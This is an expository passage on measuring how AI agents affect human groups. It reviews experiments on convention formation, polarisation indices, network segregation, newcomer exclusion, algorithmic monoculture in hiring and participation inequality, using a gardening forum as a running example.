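Evaluators can also measure agreement, meaning how many members follow the same convention or how similarly they phrase something. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* to test what happens as agents make up a larger share of the group.

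Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired members at random and showed them all the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Each member described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money. There was no correct answer, so a group could reach a shared description only through many small adjustments between pairs. The human members, recruited from universities in China, knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many AIs were in the group.

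Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the similarity between two members' final descriptions, averaged over all pairs. Agreement was 0.695 in the group without agents.

| Agent share | People | Agents | Final agreement, compared with no agents | Pairs consisting of two agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 24 | 0 | – | 0% |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | +8.0% | 1% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | −23.1% | 10% |
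| 50% | 12 | 12 | −14.5% | 24% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | +4.3% | 55% |

With three agents, the agents seemed to move towards the people's language more than the people moved towards theirs, although three are too few to be sure. When agents made up a third or more of the group, the people moved more than the agents did. Chen and colleagues think agreement suffered at the middle shares because neither side fully adapted to the other. At 75%, the group settled on the agents' kind of description. Typical words in the final descriptions were "rabbit" and "sit" in the 12.5% group, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the 75% group. A language model rated from 0 to 1 how far each description likened the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 in the 12.5% group and 0.05 in the 75% group.

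It took a larger share of agents to spread their ideas than to spread their words. Chen and colleagues report that when agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the final words, meaning those that appeared in each of the last five rounds. This percentage is adjusted for the number of agents and people, so 50% would mean that both had contributed in proportion to their numbers. A score of 60.7% means that in a word's first three rounds, each agent used it about one and a half times as often as each person did. Without the adjustment, the agents' contribution would be roughly 44%, still well above their one-third share of the group. The researchers also grouped descriptions by meaning and repeated the calculation for ideas. The agents' score was only about 36% when they made up a third of the group, but it reached 100% when they made up 75%.

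### Adoption and persistence

Adoption and persistence help to explain the agents' influence. Adoption is how much closer members' descriptions move to their partner's after an exchange, and persistence is how similar their own descriptions are from one round to the next. Everybody adopted less and persisted more as the game went on, but people adopted more than agents early on and changed their behaviour more overall. The agents' descriptions were also similar from the start because the agents were copies of one model, so a person who met several of them would hear much the same description each time.

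Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the agents' instructions at the one-third share. Telling agents to keep their own wording lowered agreement by a further 9.6% and more than doubled the ratio of their influence on ideas to their influence on words. Telling them to adopt their partner's wording reduced that ratio by 43% without significantly changing agreement. A few lines of instructions can therefore change an agent's effect on a group, so evaluators should test the agent with the instructions it will have after release.

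The effect also depends on which model runs the agents. When the researchers switched to a smaller model from the same family, agreement when agents made up a third of the group rose from 0.534 to 0.725, above the level in the group without agents. The smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent, so it influenced people less and they converged among themselves. In this case the more capable model disrupted the group more, and a developer who tested the weaker model but released the stronger one would have had no warning.

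The experiment's main weakness is its small number of groups. Its 127 human participants were exactly enough for one group of 24 in each of the eight conditions. The statistical tests treat members as separate observations, although they had influenced each other for 40 rounds. If one person in the 33.3% group had started with a catchy or confusing description, the whole group could have reached a different result. The experiment therefore needs repeating with many groups per share to confirm the exact percentages, and even the dip in the middle. The evidence about mechanisms is somewhat stronger, since the results of changing the instructions and the model mostly fit the explanation.

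The experiment also used a single tangram, one family of models and random pairing. Nobody started with an established convention, so the experiment is about how conventions form, which is not quite the same as drift. The researchers also didn't remove the agents afterwards to see whether people kept talking about triangles.

### Why agreement alone would pass the 75% group

Suppose a developer would release an agent only if agreement fell by no more than 5%. The agent would fail in the groups with 33.3% and 50% agents. It would pass in the group with 75% agents, where agreement was higher than in the group with none.

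One reason is that most of the score measures whether copies of one model agree with each other, which they did before the game started. A group of 24 has 276 possible pairs. If 18 members are agents, 153 of those pairs consist of two agents and only 15 of two people. An evaluator should at least calculate agreement among the people separately.

Even that wouldn't show whose description the group adopted, or whether people liked it. In a questionnaire after the game, participants in the 75% group endorsed the final description less than those in the 12.5% group, but they were more willing to take wording from partners they thought were AIs than from partners they thought were people. At lower shares, the pattern was reversed. This result comes from only six people, but it makes sense in Bicchieri's terms, because people who expect everyone else to say "triangle" have a reason to say it too,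 whatever they think of it. To notice this, an evaluator would need the survey, the content of the descriptions and a measure of who moved towards whose wording. The evaluator would still have to judge whether the shift is harmful.

### Tipping points

Before there were language-model agents, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many people it takes to overturn a convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, and earned money when they matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, most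 of the others switched. In one comparison, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% threshold to be universal, so it isn't a reliable safety limit for agents. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents made up a third of the group (8 of 24) and disrupted it without taking it over. Unlike Centola's confederates, who all pushed one name and never gave way, Chen's agents adapted to their partners, and the group had no convention to overturn.

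The threshold also depends on the model. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with agents only, usually 24 copies of one model choosing among letters. Without central coordination, every group came to use a single letter. The researchers then added agents committed to a different one. With Llama-3-70B, one committed agent in a group of 48 was enough to overturn the weaker of two conventions. With the older Llama-2-70B, committed agents had to make up 67% of the group in the hardest case.

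Even the choice of letter was hard to predict from agents tested alone. A Llama-3.1-70B agent choosing between Q and M for the first time picked M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction it picked M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how the agent responded to its history. After one particular sequence of two mismatches it chose M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Groups then reinforced this small bias until M became the usual winner. The models are old and the letters are arbitrary, so the numbers won't carry over to a forum, but the experiment shows that a group can have a bias that its members lack when tested alone.

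### Turn-taking on a one-lane road

A social norm is harder to study this way, because following it has to involve a sacrifice. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet. In each of ten rounds, paired drivers approached each other on a one-lane road. Drivers earned more for arriving sooner, but leaving the road to let the other car pass cut their speed by 75%. The fair solution is to take turns giving way.

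Some cars had automatic braking, which gave drivers time to decide who should yield. Others had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if nobody had yielded. Among pairs who could send each other "Go ahead" and "Thank you", turn-taking occurred in 24.7% of rounds with manual driving, 32.0% with automatic braking and none with automatic steering. Drivers with automatic steering crashed less than manual drivers and earned more, about 65 cents a round compared with 56. Automatic steering would therefore have scored better than manual driving on a test of safety and efficiency, even though it eliminated turn-taking.

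The drivers may have been responding to new incentives rather than changing their norms. Automatic steering prevents head-on crashes, so driving straight on becomes each driver's best choice whatever the other does. To check, Shirado and colleagues gave 15 pairs automatic steering for five rounds and then switched it off. They compared the change in these pairs' behaviour with the change in pairs who kept it throughout. Drivers didn't become significantly more likely to give way, even though the old incentives had returned.

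That is some evidence of a lasting effect, but 15 pairs and five rounds are too few to rule out a slow recovery. The pairs had also never driven together without the steering, so they may have failed to develop a norm rather than lost one. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 120 new pairs, again found that automatic steering made people more self-interested. This effect outweighed the cooperation that a more realistic setting encouraged. A forum trial could also switch the agent off, but with members who had the norm before it arrived, and keep measuring for months.

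## Three kinds of polarisation and how to measure them

Members of the gardening forum could keep all their habits and still fall out over peat, which makes good compost but comes from bogs that store carbon. Their opinions might move apart until nobody is left in the middle. The two sides might come to dislike each other, which political scientists call affective polarisation. Or they might stop replying to each other, which is segregation. An agent can change one of these without changing the others, so an evaluator who reports that polarisation fell has to say which kind.

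### Divided opinions

Give each member's opinion a number from 0 (ban peat) to 1 (allow it freely). The simplest measure of division is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean opinion:

Variance = (1/N) × [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (x_N − x̄)²]

Two groups of 80 gardeners can have the same variance even if only one is split into two camps. In group A, 40 members sit at 0.25 and 40 at 0.75, with nobody in between. In group B, 10 sit at 0, 60 at 0.5 and 10 at 1, so most are moderates, with a small fringe on each side. Both groups have a mean of 0.5. Everybody in A is 0.25 from the mean, so the variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. In B, a quarter of the members are 0.5 from the mean and the rest are on it, so the variance is ¼ × 0.5² = 0.0625. An agent could therefore turn B into A without changing the variance.

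The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index in 1994 that does separate the two. It adds up the antagonism that each person feels towards each other person. Antagonism grows with the distance between their opinions, and also with the size of the person's own camp, on the theory that people with more allies identify more strongly with their side. If πᵢ is the proportion of members in camp *i* and yᵢ is that camp's opinion, the index is

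P = K × Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ¹⁺ᵅ × πⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The exponent α sets how much the size of one's own camp matters, and K only sets the scale. With α = 1 and K = 1, each camp in group A contributes ½² × ½ × ½ = 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. Group B's total is about 0.086.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Esteban–Ray index, α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Esteban–Ray index, α = 1 | 0.125 | 0.086 |

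If α is 0 and the distances are squared, the double sum is exactly twice the variance, so A and B tie again. Raising α to 1 while keeping the distances squared is enough to put A ahead.

The index can also give odd results. In group B, about 0.070 of the 0.086 comes from the antagonism of the 60 moderates towards the two fringes, and only 0.004 from the fringes' antagonism towards each other. If α is above about 2.4, the large middle camp gets so much weight that B scores as more polarised than A. Esteban and Ray's axioms rule out exponents that high, but *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, 2025) shows that the original restrictions depend partly on treating people as infinitely divisible. Without that assumption, a wider family of indices satisfies the same axioms, and some of them rank societies more sensibly than the standard index does in cases where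 the right ranking seems obvious. Evaluators therefore have a choice of formula, and should make it before the test, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the one that makes the agent look good.

### Hostile feelings

Surveys usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The measure is the average gap between the two ratings:

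Gap = (1/N) × Σᵢ (rating of own side by member *i* − rating of other side by member *i*)

Suppose peat users rate each other 80 and their opponents 40, a gap of 40. The gap falls to 30 whether they rate their opponents ten degrees higher or each other ten degrees lower. Those are very different outcomes for a forum, so testers should report both ratings as well as the gap.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether using AI to reorder people's feeds can change such feelings. They had 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days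 with ordinary feeds, some participants spent a week with the flagged posts pushed far down. In a parallel experiment, others spent the week with extra flagged posts added. Each experiment had its own control group with unchanged feeds.

In the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to including zero, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, which is reassuring. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the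 shifts lasted. It also asked only about feelings towards the other party, so it couldn't measure the gap between those and people's feelings towards their own party.

A much longer trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), measured both halves. It assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Across the five rankings, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The trial found no effect on empathy for the other party or on support for political violence, although general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

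Both trials assigned feeds to individuals, whose friends mostly kept their ordinary ones. They therefore estimate how a changed feed affects one person, not how changing everyone's feed would affect the group. Stray and colleagues expect the group effect to be larger, partly because politicians and other heavy posters would have a reason to write differently. That is plausible, but their design couldn't test it.

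### Who talks to whom

For segregation, an evaluator needs a record of links, such as who replied to whom. Newman (2003), in *Mixing patterns in networks*, proposed measures of assortativity, the tendency of linked people to be alike. When members belong to distinct camps, the coefficient is

r = (s − c) / (1 − c)

where *s* is the share of links that stay within a camp and *c* is the share that would do so if people ignored camps. If the forum has two equally active camps and 90% of replies stay within them, then c = 0.5 and r = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. If one camp accounts for nine tenths of the activity, c is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the same 90% gives an r of only 0.44. When opinions are numbers instead of camps, r is the ordinary correlation between the opinions at the two ends of a link. Either way, 0 means that opinion makes no difference to who talks to whom.

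*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) used this measure to test AI writing help on 711 people in 80 sessions. Participants first gave their views on seven political topics, using a seven-point scale. Each session had 6 to 15 people, who discussed the topic on which they were most evenly divided. They talked in chat rooms of three or four people for four three-minute rounds. After each round they could stay, move to another room or open a new one.

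In 20 sessions, people wrote without help. In another 20, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the user's own view, with instructions to reinforce that view "even if it is divisive". In a further 20, it was also given the views of the others in the room, with instructions to acknowledge their points, look for common ground and sound cooperative while staying true to the user's own position. Huq and colleagues call the first kind of help individual assistance and the second relational assistance. Users could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

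Assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the session under relational assistance, but stayed level or rose slightly without assistance. The two trends differed by 0.056 per round (95% interval 0.017 to 0.095). Individual assistance had no detectable effect on assortativity.

But the average difference in opinion between rooms, which grew even in the unassisted sessions, grew significantly faster with individual assistance. People also gained conversation partners faster although the number of rooms hardly changed, which suggests that some rooms filled up while others shrank. A few people left in small, distant rooms could widen the differences between room averages without having enough links to affect the correlation much. An evaluator who had measured only assortativity would have passed this assistant.

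The last 20 sessions, which the researchers added in May 2026, had no AI. Instead, the advice that had guided the relational assistant stayed on screen as an instruction to participants. It made their messages slightly more positive and had no detectable effect on segregation. Because these sessions took place most of a year after the others, participants weren't randomly assigned to the instruction or the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than those within the main experiment.

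### From the tone of a message to the choice of a room

Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stated opinion. Segregation fell because people sorted themselves into rooms differently. Relational assistance changed which rooms people ended up in, but not how often they moved. About a third of participants changed rooms after each round, with no significant difference between the conditions.

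Huq and colleagues propose a three-step cycle. Relational suggestions make the conversation friendlier. People in a friendly room are more willing to stay with, or join, those who disagree with them. Because the assistant takes account of who is now in the room, the conversation stays friendly as the room becomes more mixed, and the cycle continues.

The evidence for the first link is good because assistants were randomly assigned to sessions. On a scale from −1 to 1, messages were 0.136 more positive with relational assistance than without help. Much of that difference came from the AI, which wrote 37% of the messages, nearly all of which users sent unedited. But the messages that people wrote themselves also became more positive, by 0.047.

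The other two links rest on correlations. Rooms that exchanged many positive messages tended to hold a wider range of opinions in the next round, but the result only just reached statistical significance. The correlation could also arise because open-minded people are both friendlier and more willing to sit with opponents. For the third link, messages in unassisted sessions became less positive as a person's distance from the rest of the room grew, and relational assistance removed most of that decline.

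A quarter of the people who had the relational assistant never used a suggestion, and those who used it most didn't end up in more varied company than the others. If the proposed causal chain is right, this makes sense, because a friendlier room affects everyone in it, including those who ignored the suggestions. An evaluator who compared users with non-users within each session would have found no effect.

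The participants were strangers who talked for twelve minutes in total and could leave a room freely. Gardeners who have known each other for years may be slower to move in either direction. Huq and colleagues also point out that less segregation isn't always good, for example when it keeps people in contact with someone who harasses them.

### Grids of people and agents

In Huq and colleagues' experiment, the AI only helped people write. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) report preliminary results from an experiment in which AI agents were participants themselves. They filled a 5 × 5 grid with statements for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at every position saw the neighbouring statements, chose the one they thought the group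 would be most likely to agree with, and rewrote it. The participants were all people, all copies of the model Grok, or half of each. Another language model then scored each statement as 1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against).

| Grid | Runs | Final variance | Final correlation between neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Agents only | 21 | 0.36 (average) | 0.33 (average) |
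| Half and half | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The variance starts at about 0.99, so all three kinds of grid converged, and the mixed one converged most. But the people-only and mixed grids were run only once each, which is too few to support a general claim. The 95% interval for the average variance of the agents-only runs was 0.22 to 0.49, wide enough to suggest that a second mixed grid could have ended with a quite different variance.

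It is also unclear whether participants' beliefs converged, because they wrote what they thought the group would accept, not what they believed, and each took part only briefly before someone else took over the position. The researchers asked for participants' own opinions only in agents-only grids, where the final variance then averaged 0.57 instead of 0.36.

The correlation between neighbours is also hard to interpret because it can come from either influence or choice. Gaubert and colleagues read 0.61 as agreement, which is fair on a grid, where nobody can move and neighbours become alike only by influencing each other. On a forum where members choose whom to answer, the same value would look like segregation, since the measure is closely related to assortativity. An evaluator has to know whether people were free to move and, if they were, whether their opinions or their links changed.

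### When the number falls and nobody has changed

Group A has 40 gardeners on each side of the peat question. If 30 of those at 0.75 get tired of an agent that keeps correcting them and leave, the variance among the remaining 50 falls from 0.0625 to 0.04, and the Esteban–Ray index falls from 0.125 to 0.08. Both measures drop by 36%, which looks like less polarisation, although nobody has changed their mind. The thermometer gap may well narrow too, if the people who left were the ones who most disliked the other side. Huq and colleagues similarly warn that a conversation can seem more consensual because the people who felt unheard have left. Those departures are an outcome in themselves, and here they also distort the measurement of polarisation.

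Agents can create the same false impression by joining the group. If 80 agents with the moderate opinion of 0.5 join the original group A and are counted as members, the variance and the Esteban–Ray index both fall by exactly half. Segregation also appears to fall, even though the gardeners still talk to the same people as before. Suppose assortativity among the gardeners is 0.8, and they now have as many exchanges with the agents as with each other. If the exchanges with agents are spread evenly over the two camps, the coefficient for the whole network is about 0.53.

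Gaubert and colleagues calculated the variance over all 25 positions, including those held by agents. If the people in the mixed grid had been as divided as those in the people-only grid, and the agents had all written neutral statements, the variance could have been as low as about 0.23, close to the reported 0.20. Counting the agents can't fully explain the low variance, though, because no statements against the claim remained in the mixed grid. The variance of the remaining 1s and 0s can't exceed 0.25, so the statements written by people must also have been less divided than in the people-only grid, where the variance was 0.45. Reporting the variance for people separately would have shown this even if some opposing statements had remained.

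### Which members to count

The measure should cover everyone who was a member when the agent arrived, including any who have since left, and the comparison group should be defined the same way.

| Who | Opinions and feelings | Segregation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members who stayed | Count | Count their links with other people |
| Members who left | Count, using a follow-up survey | Report how many left from each camp, since they have no links to count |
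| People who joined later | Report separately | Report with and without them |
| People who write with an agent's help | Count, using a survey and not their posts | Count |
| Agents with their own accounts | Leave out | Leave out, and report links between people and agents separately |

Newcomers need a separate line because the agent may have influenced who joined. The score leaves out the agents, but any influence they have on people will still appear in the people's own answers. The survey matters for people who write with a model's help because their posts may be partly the model's work. Huq and colleagues did this well by calculating assortativity only between people, using the opinions participants had stated themselves.

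Participants also drop out of field experiments. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, 1,256 of the 1,662 people who qualified finished, and Stray and colleagues analysed 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed their extension. Both teams checked whether the losses differed between their comparison groups and found no sign that they did. This is the right check, although equal numbers can drop out of two groups for different reasons.

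If members who left can't be reached, the evaluator can at least calculate how much their missing opinions could change the result. With 30 of group A's 80 gardeners missing, the true variance could be as low as 0.025, if they all moved to the average opinion of those who stayed, or as high as 0.133, if they went to the two extremes. The variance before the agent arrived was 0.0625, which lies between these two figures, so the evaluator can't tell whether opinions have become more or less divided.

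## Exclusion from a group and how to measure it

Exclusion means that members or would-be members lose the ability to enter a group, to get answers from it, or to influence it. An agent can affect each of these separately. On a gardening forum, an agent that screens applications to join may turn away people who write in broken English. If it decides which posts appear at the top of the page, some questions may never get a reply. If it summarises a long thread about next year's seed swap and leaves out one member's proposal, that member loses influence over the swap even if the proposal got plenty of replies.

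Someone who reads the forum every week and never posts isn't necessarily excluded, and may be getting everything they want from it. The evaluator can't tell from the logs whether a silent reader is contented or has given up. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) cites earlier research in which people's main reasons for staying quiet included feeling unwelcome, not fitting in and getting too little response. Comparing the number of silent members on forums with and without the agent helps but isn't conclusive, because some members may have stopped posting after the agent answered their questions in private. The evaluator therefore has to ask quiet members whether they wanted to post and what stopped them.

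Exclusion also differs from unequal treatment in a single response, such as a curt answer to someone with a foreign-sounding name. An agent can exclude people while applying the same rule to everyone. For example, if it closes every plant-identification thread that has no photo, members who can't take a photo lose their chance of an answer.

### Getting in

The usual measure of entry is newcomer retention, the share of newcomers who are still active after a set time. For example, an evaluator might count the newcomers who post again between two and six months after their first post.

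Retention should be calculated as a share of everyone who tried to join, not only those admitted. Suppose 100 people try to join a forum, it admits them all, and 20 stay. An agent then starts screening applications. It turns away 60 of the next 100 applicants, and 16 of the remaining 40 stay. Retention among admitted newcomers has doubled from 20% to 40%, but the forum has gained 16 members instead of 20.

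Wikipedia is the best-known case of automated tools being linked to falling retention. The number of active editors on the English-language site grew quickly until 2007 and then began to decline. During the growth, volunteers had built bots to undo suspicious edits and cope with vandalism. These bots needed the community's approval to run. Volunteers had also built programs such as Huggle, which let a person undo suspicious edits from a queue with one click and sent a standard warning to the editor who had made each one. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Aaron Halfaker and colleagues argued that these tools, and stricter quality control in general, had driven away the newcomers Wikipedia needed.

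To check whether fewer newcomers were staying because newcomers had become worse, Halfaker and colleagues had people rate samples of their early edits. The share of newcomers editing in good faith had been roughly stable since about 2006, while fewer and fewer of them stayed. It is harder to rule out that newcomers had fewer easy things to do once volunteers had written the obvious articles, which could have led to more rejected edits and departures even without the tools. The study can't fully separate these causes because edits weren't rejected at random. When Nathan TeBlunthuis and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on hundreds of other wikis in 2018, they also found that newcomers with rejected edits were less likely to stay, but they couldn't test the role of automated tools. The evidence that rejection discourages newcomers is therefore better than the evidence that automation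 made this worse, although one-click tools do make rejecting edits easy.

### Rejection by every gatekeeper

Somebody whom one gardening forum turns away can try another, unless the other forums use the same agent. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this problem. It divides the share of people whom every gatekeeper rejects by the share to expect if the gatekeepers decided independently:

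Ratio = (observed share rejected by all) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

Here f₁ is the share of applicants that the first gatekeeper rejects, and so on up to fₖ for the last. A ratio of 1 means that rejections coincide as often as chance would predict. If three forums each reject 20% of applicants independently, all three reject the same person 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If they all use one agent that judges identically for each forum, all three reject the same person 20% of the time, and the ratio is 20/0.8 = 25.

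| Each forum rejects | All three reject, if independent | All three reject, if identical | Ratio | Extra people shut out, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.8% | 20% | 25 | 192 |
| 80% | 51.2% | 80% | 1.6 | 288 |

The second row shows why the ratio isn't enough by itself. Strict forums have a much lower ratio than lenient ones because many people would have failed everywhere even without the shared agent, but in strict forums the agent shuts out more people who would otherwise have been accepted somewhere. An evaluator should report the difference as well as the ratio.

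A high ratio also doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because every forum should reject the same spammers, and human moderators would often agree about them. The useful comparison is between the ratio with the agent and the ratio when people made the decisions.

The best real-world evidence comes from hiring, where the same person often applies to several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as attention and appetite for risk. The company kept the results for 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against an applicant at every one of these employers during that time.

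Among people who applied for four positions, the algorithms rejected 10% from all four. The average rejection rate per position was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. Nobody seems to have been unacceptable everywhere. When the researchers used 495 of the company's models to score 939 applicants, each applicant passed at least 52 of the models.

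For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American firms, which did not all share one screening system. Rejections coincided about as often as chance predicts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment used résumés designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in how qualified they are, so even independent human recruiters would often reject the same ones.

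### When the gatekeepers use different models

Choosing agents from different companies would only partly protect forums from this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

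*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model (90.5%). Having several models vote on who may join a forum is therefore a poor safeguard.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably bad candidates, so not all of the gap is due to mistakes in the rankings.

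Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage of development at which models start to agree. They compared ten models from different companies with their base versions, which had not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model chose between pairs of job applicants. The researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time, which would happen about 1% of the time if each model's preference were a coin flip. The base versions excluded 5.6% of applicants and the finished versions 17.3%. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, so each model had probably become a better recruiter even though more applicants were now rejected by nearly all of them. The percentages depend on the artificial choice between two people, but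 the increase is worrying for anyone who plans to test agents one by one.

Using the same model everywhere can also benefit some people. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, each firm could hire one person, and the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when every firm used the same model. This was because the highly rated applicants had many offers to choose from. When the number of jobs is fixed, turning one person away also leaves a place for another. Most forums have no fixed number of places, so rejecting one gardener doesn't help the next.

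Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong, or just unlucky, for someone to be rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses Kathleen Creel's argument that people who are shut out can reasonably object if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to someone else. On forums, having a human hear appeals might be such an alternative.

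### Getting an answer

Once people have joined a group, the simplest measure of exclusion is the share of posts, or of members who post, that get no reply within a set time. Chakraborty and colleagues used the share of members in November 2026 to test whether agents can help. They placed 221 students in nine threads about Thanksgiving, which stayed open for four days. Three threads had only people, three also had generic agents, and three also had agents with personas based on the writing of real Reddit users. After every two comments by people, one agent got a chance to respond. The agents had ordinary names and were not labeled as AI, although the consent form had warned all the students that AI might take part.

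| | People only | Generic agents | Agents with personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other people, per participant | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Participants who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| "Felt heard", from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Similarity between people's posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Nearly all of the large gain in the first row consists of replies from agents. In the threads with generic agents, 74 people sent each other about 26 replies (0.35 × 74). Even if every reply went to a different person, 48 of the 74, or 65%, got no reply from another human, slightly more than the 63% in the threads without agents. With personas, the roughly 37 replies between people could have reached at most half the participants. If those replies were spread as they were in the threads without agents, about 61% of participants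 got no human reply, only slightly below the 63% without agents.

An evaluator should therefore report both the share of members who got no reply at all and the share who got no reply from a person. Which figure matters more depends on what the member wants. Someone with blighted tomatoes wants a correct answer and may not care who wrote it, but someone new to the area who hopes to meet other gardeners will care whether a person replied.

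Students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and nobody in the people-only threads got one that fast. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that quick replies keep people in the discussion. I'd expect the threads with agents to show more second posts if that were the main effect, but the shares were almost identical. -

More encouragingly, people's posts became less alike when agents took part, with more about games, films and other holidays, and less about football. This happened even though agents' own comments tend to be alike. In the same researchers' simulations of 120 Reddit threads, comments by generic agents had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.23 for the original human comments. Perhaps the agents' questions led people away from the obvious topics. But there were only three threads of each kind, so one thread that stayed on football could account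 for much of the difference.

### Having influence

Members can't influence a discussion they take no part in, so evaluators often start with how unequally people participate. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, works for posts too. If xᵢ is the number of posts by member *i*, x̄ is the average and N is the number of members, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N²x̄)

The Gini coefficient of posts per member is 0 if everyone posts equally often, and close to 1 if one member of a large group writes everything. Suppose five members of a gardening forum post four times a week and another five post once. The coefficient is 0.3. If the five quieter members stop posting, it rises to 0.5 if the evaluator counts them as members with zero posts, but falls to 0 if the evaluator counts only people who posted that week. The second method makes the forum look perfectly equal even though half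 its members have stopped taking part. As with polarisation, the calculation should cover everyone who was a member when the agent arrived, and leave out the agents.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether a bot can make participation more balanced. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing the use of AI in healthcare. Three times during the discussion, ArgumentBot compared the conversation with a list of arguments and introduced one that nobody had raised. In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups mentioned an average of 16.2 different arguments with the bot and 14.7 without it. The bot also increased the number of arguments in a second experiment, with 2,611 people. The researchers found no effect on the balance of participation in either experiment.

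That null result is weak evidence because of how they measured balance. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average. Those ratios average exactly 1 in every group, whether four people write five comments each or one person writes 17 and the others write one each. If the analysis compared average ratios, as the description suggests, it would have found almost nothing whatever the bot did. That would explain why all six estimates are within 0.015 standard deviations of zero, when chance alone would normally scatter them by about 0.06. A measure of spread, such as the Gini coefficient, would have shown whether the bot affected balance.

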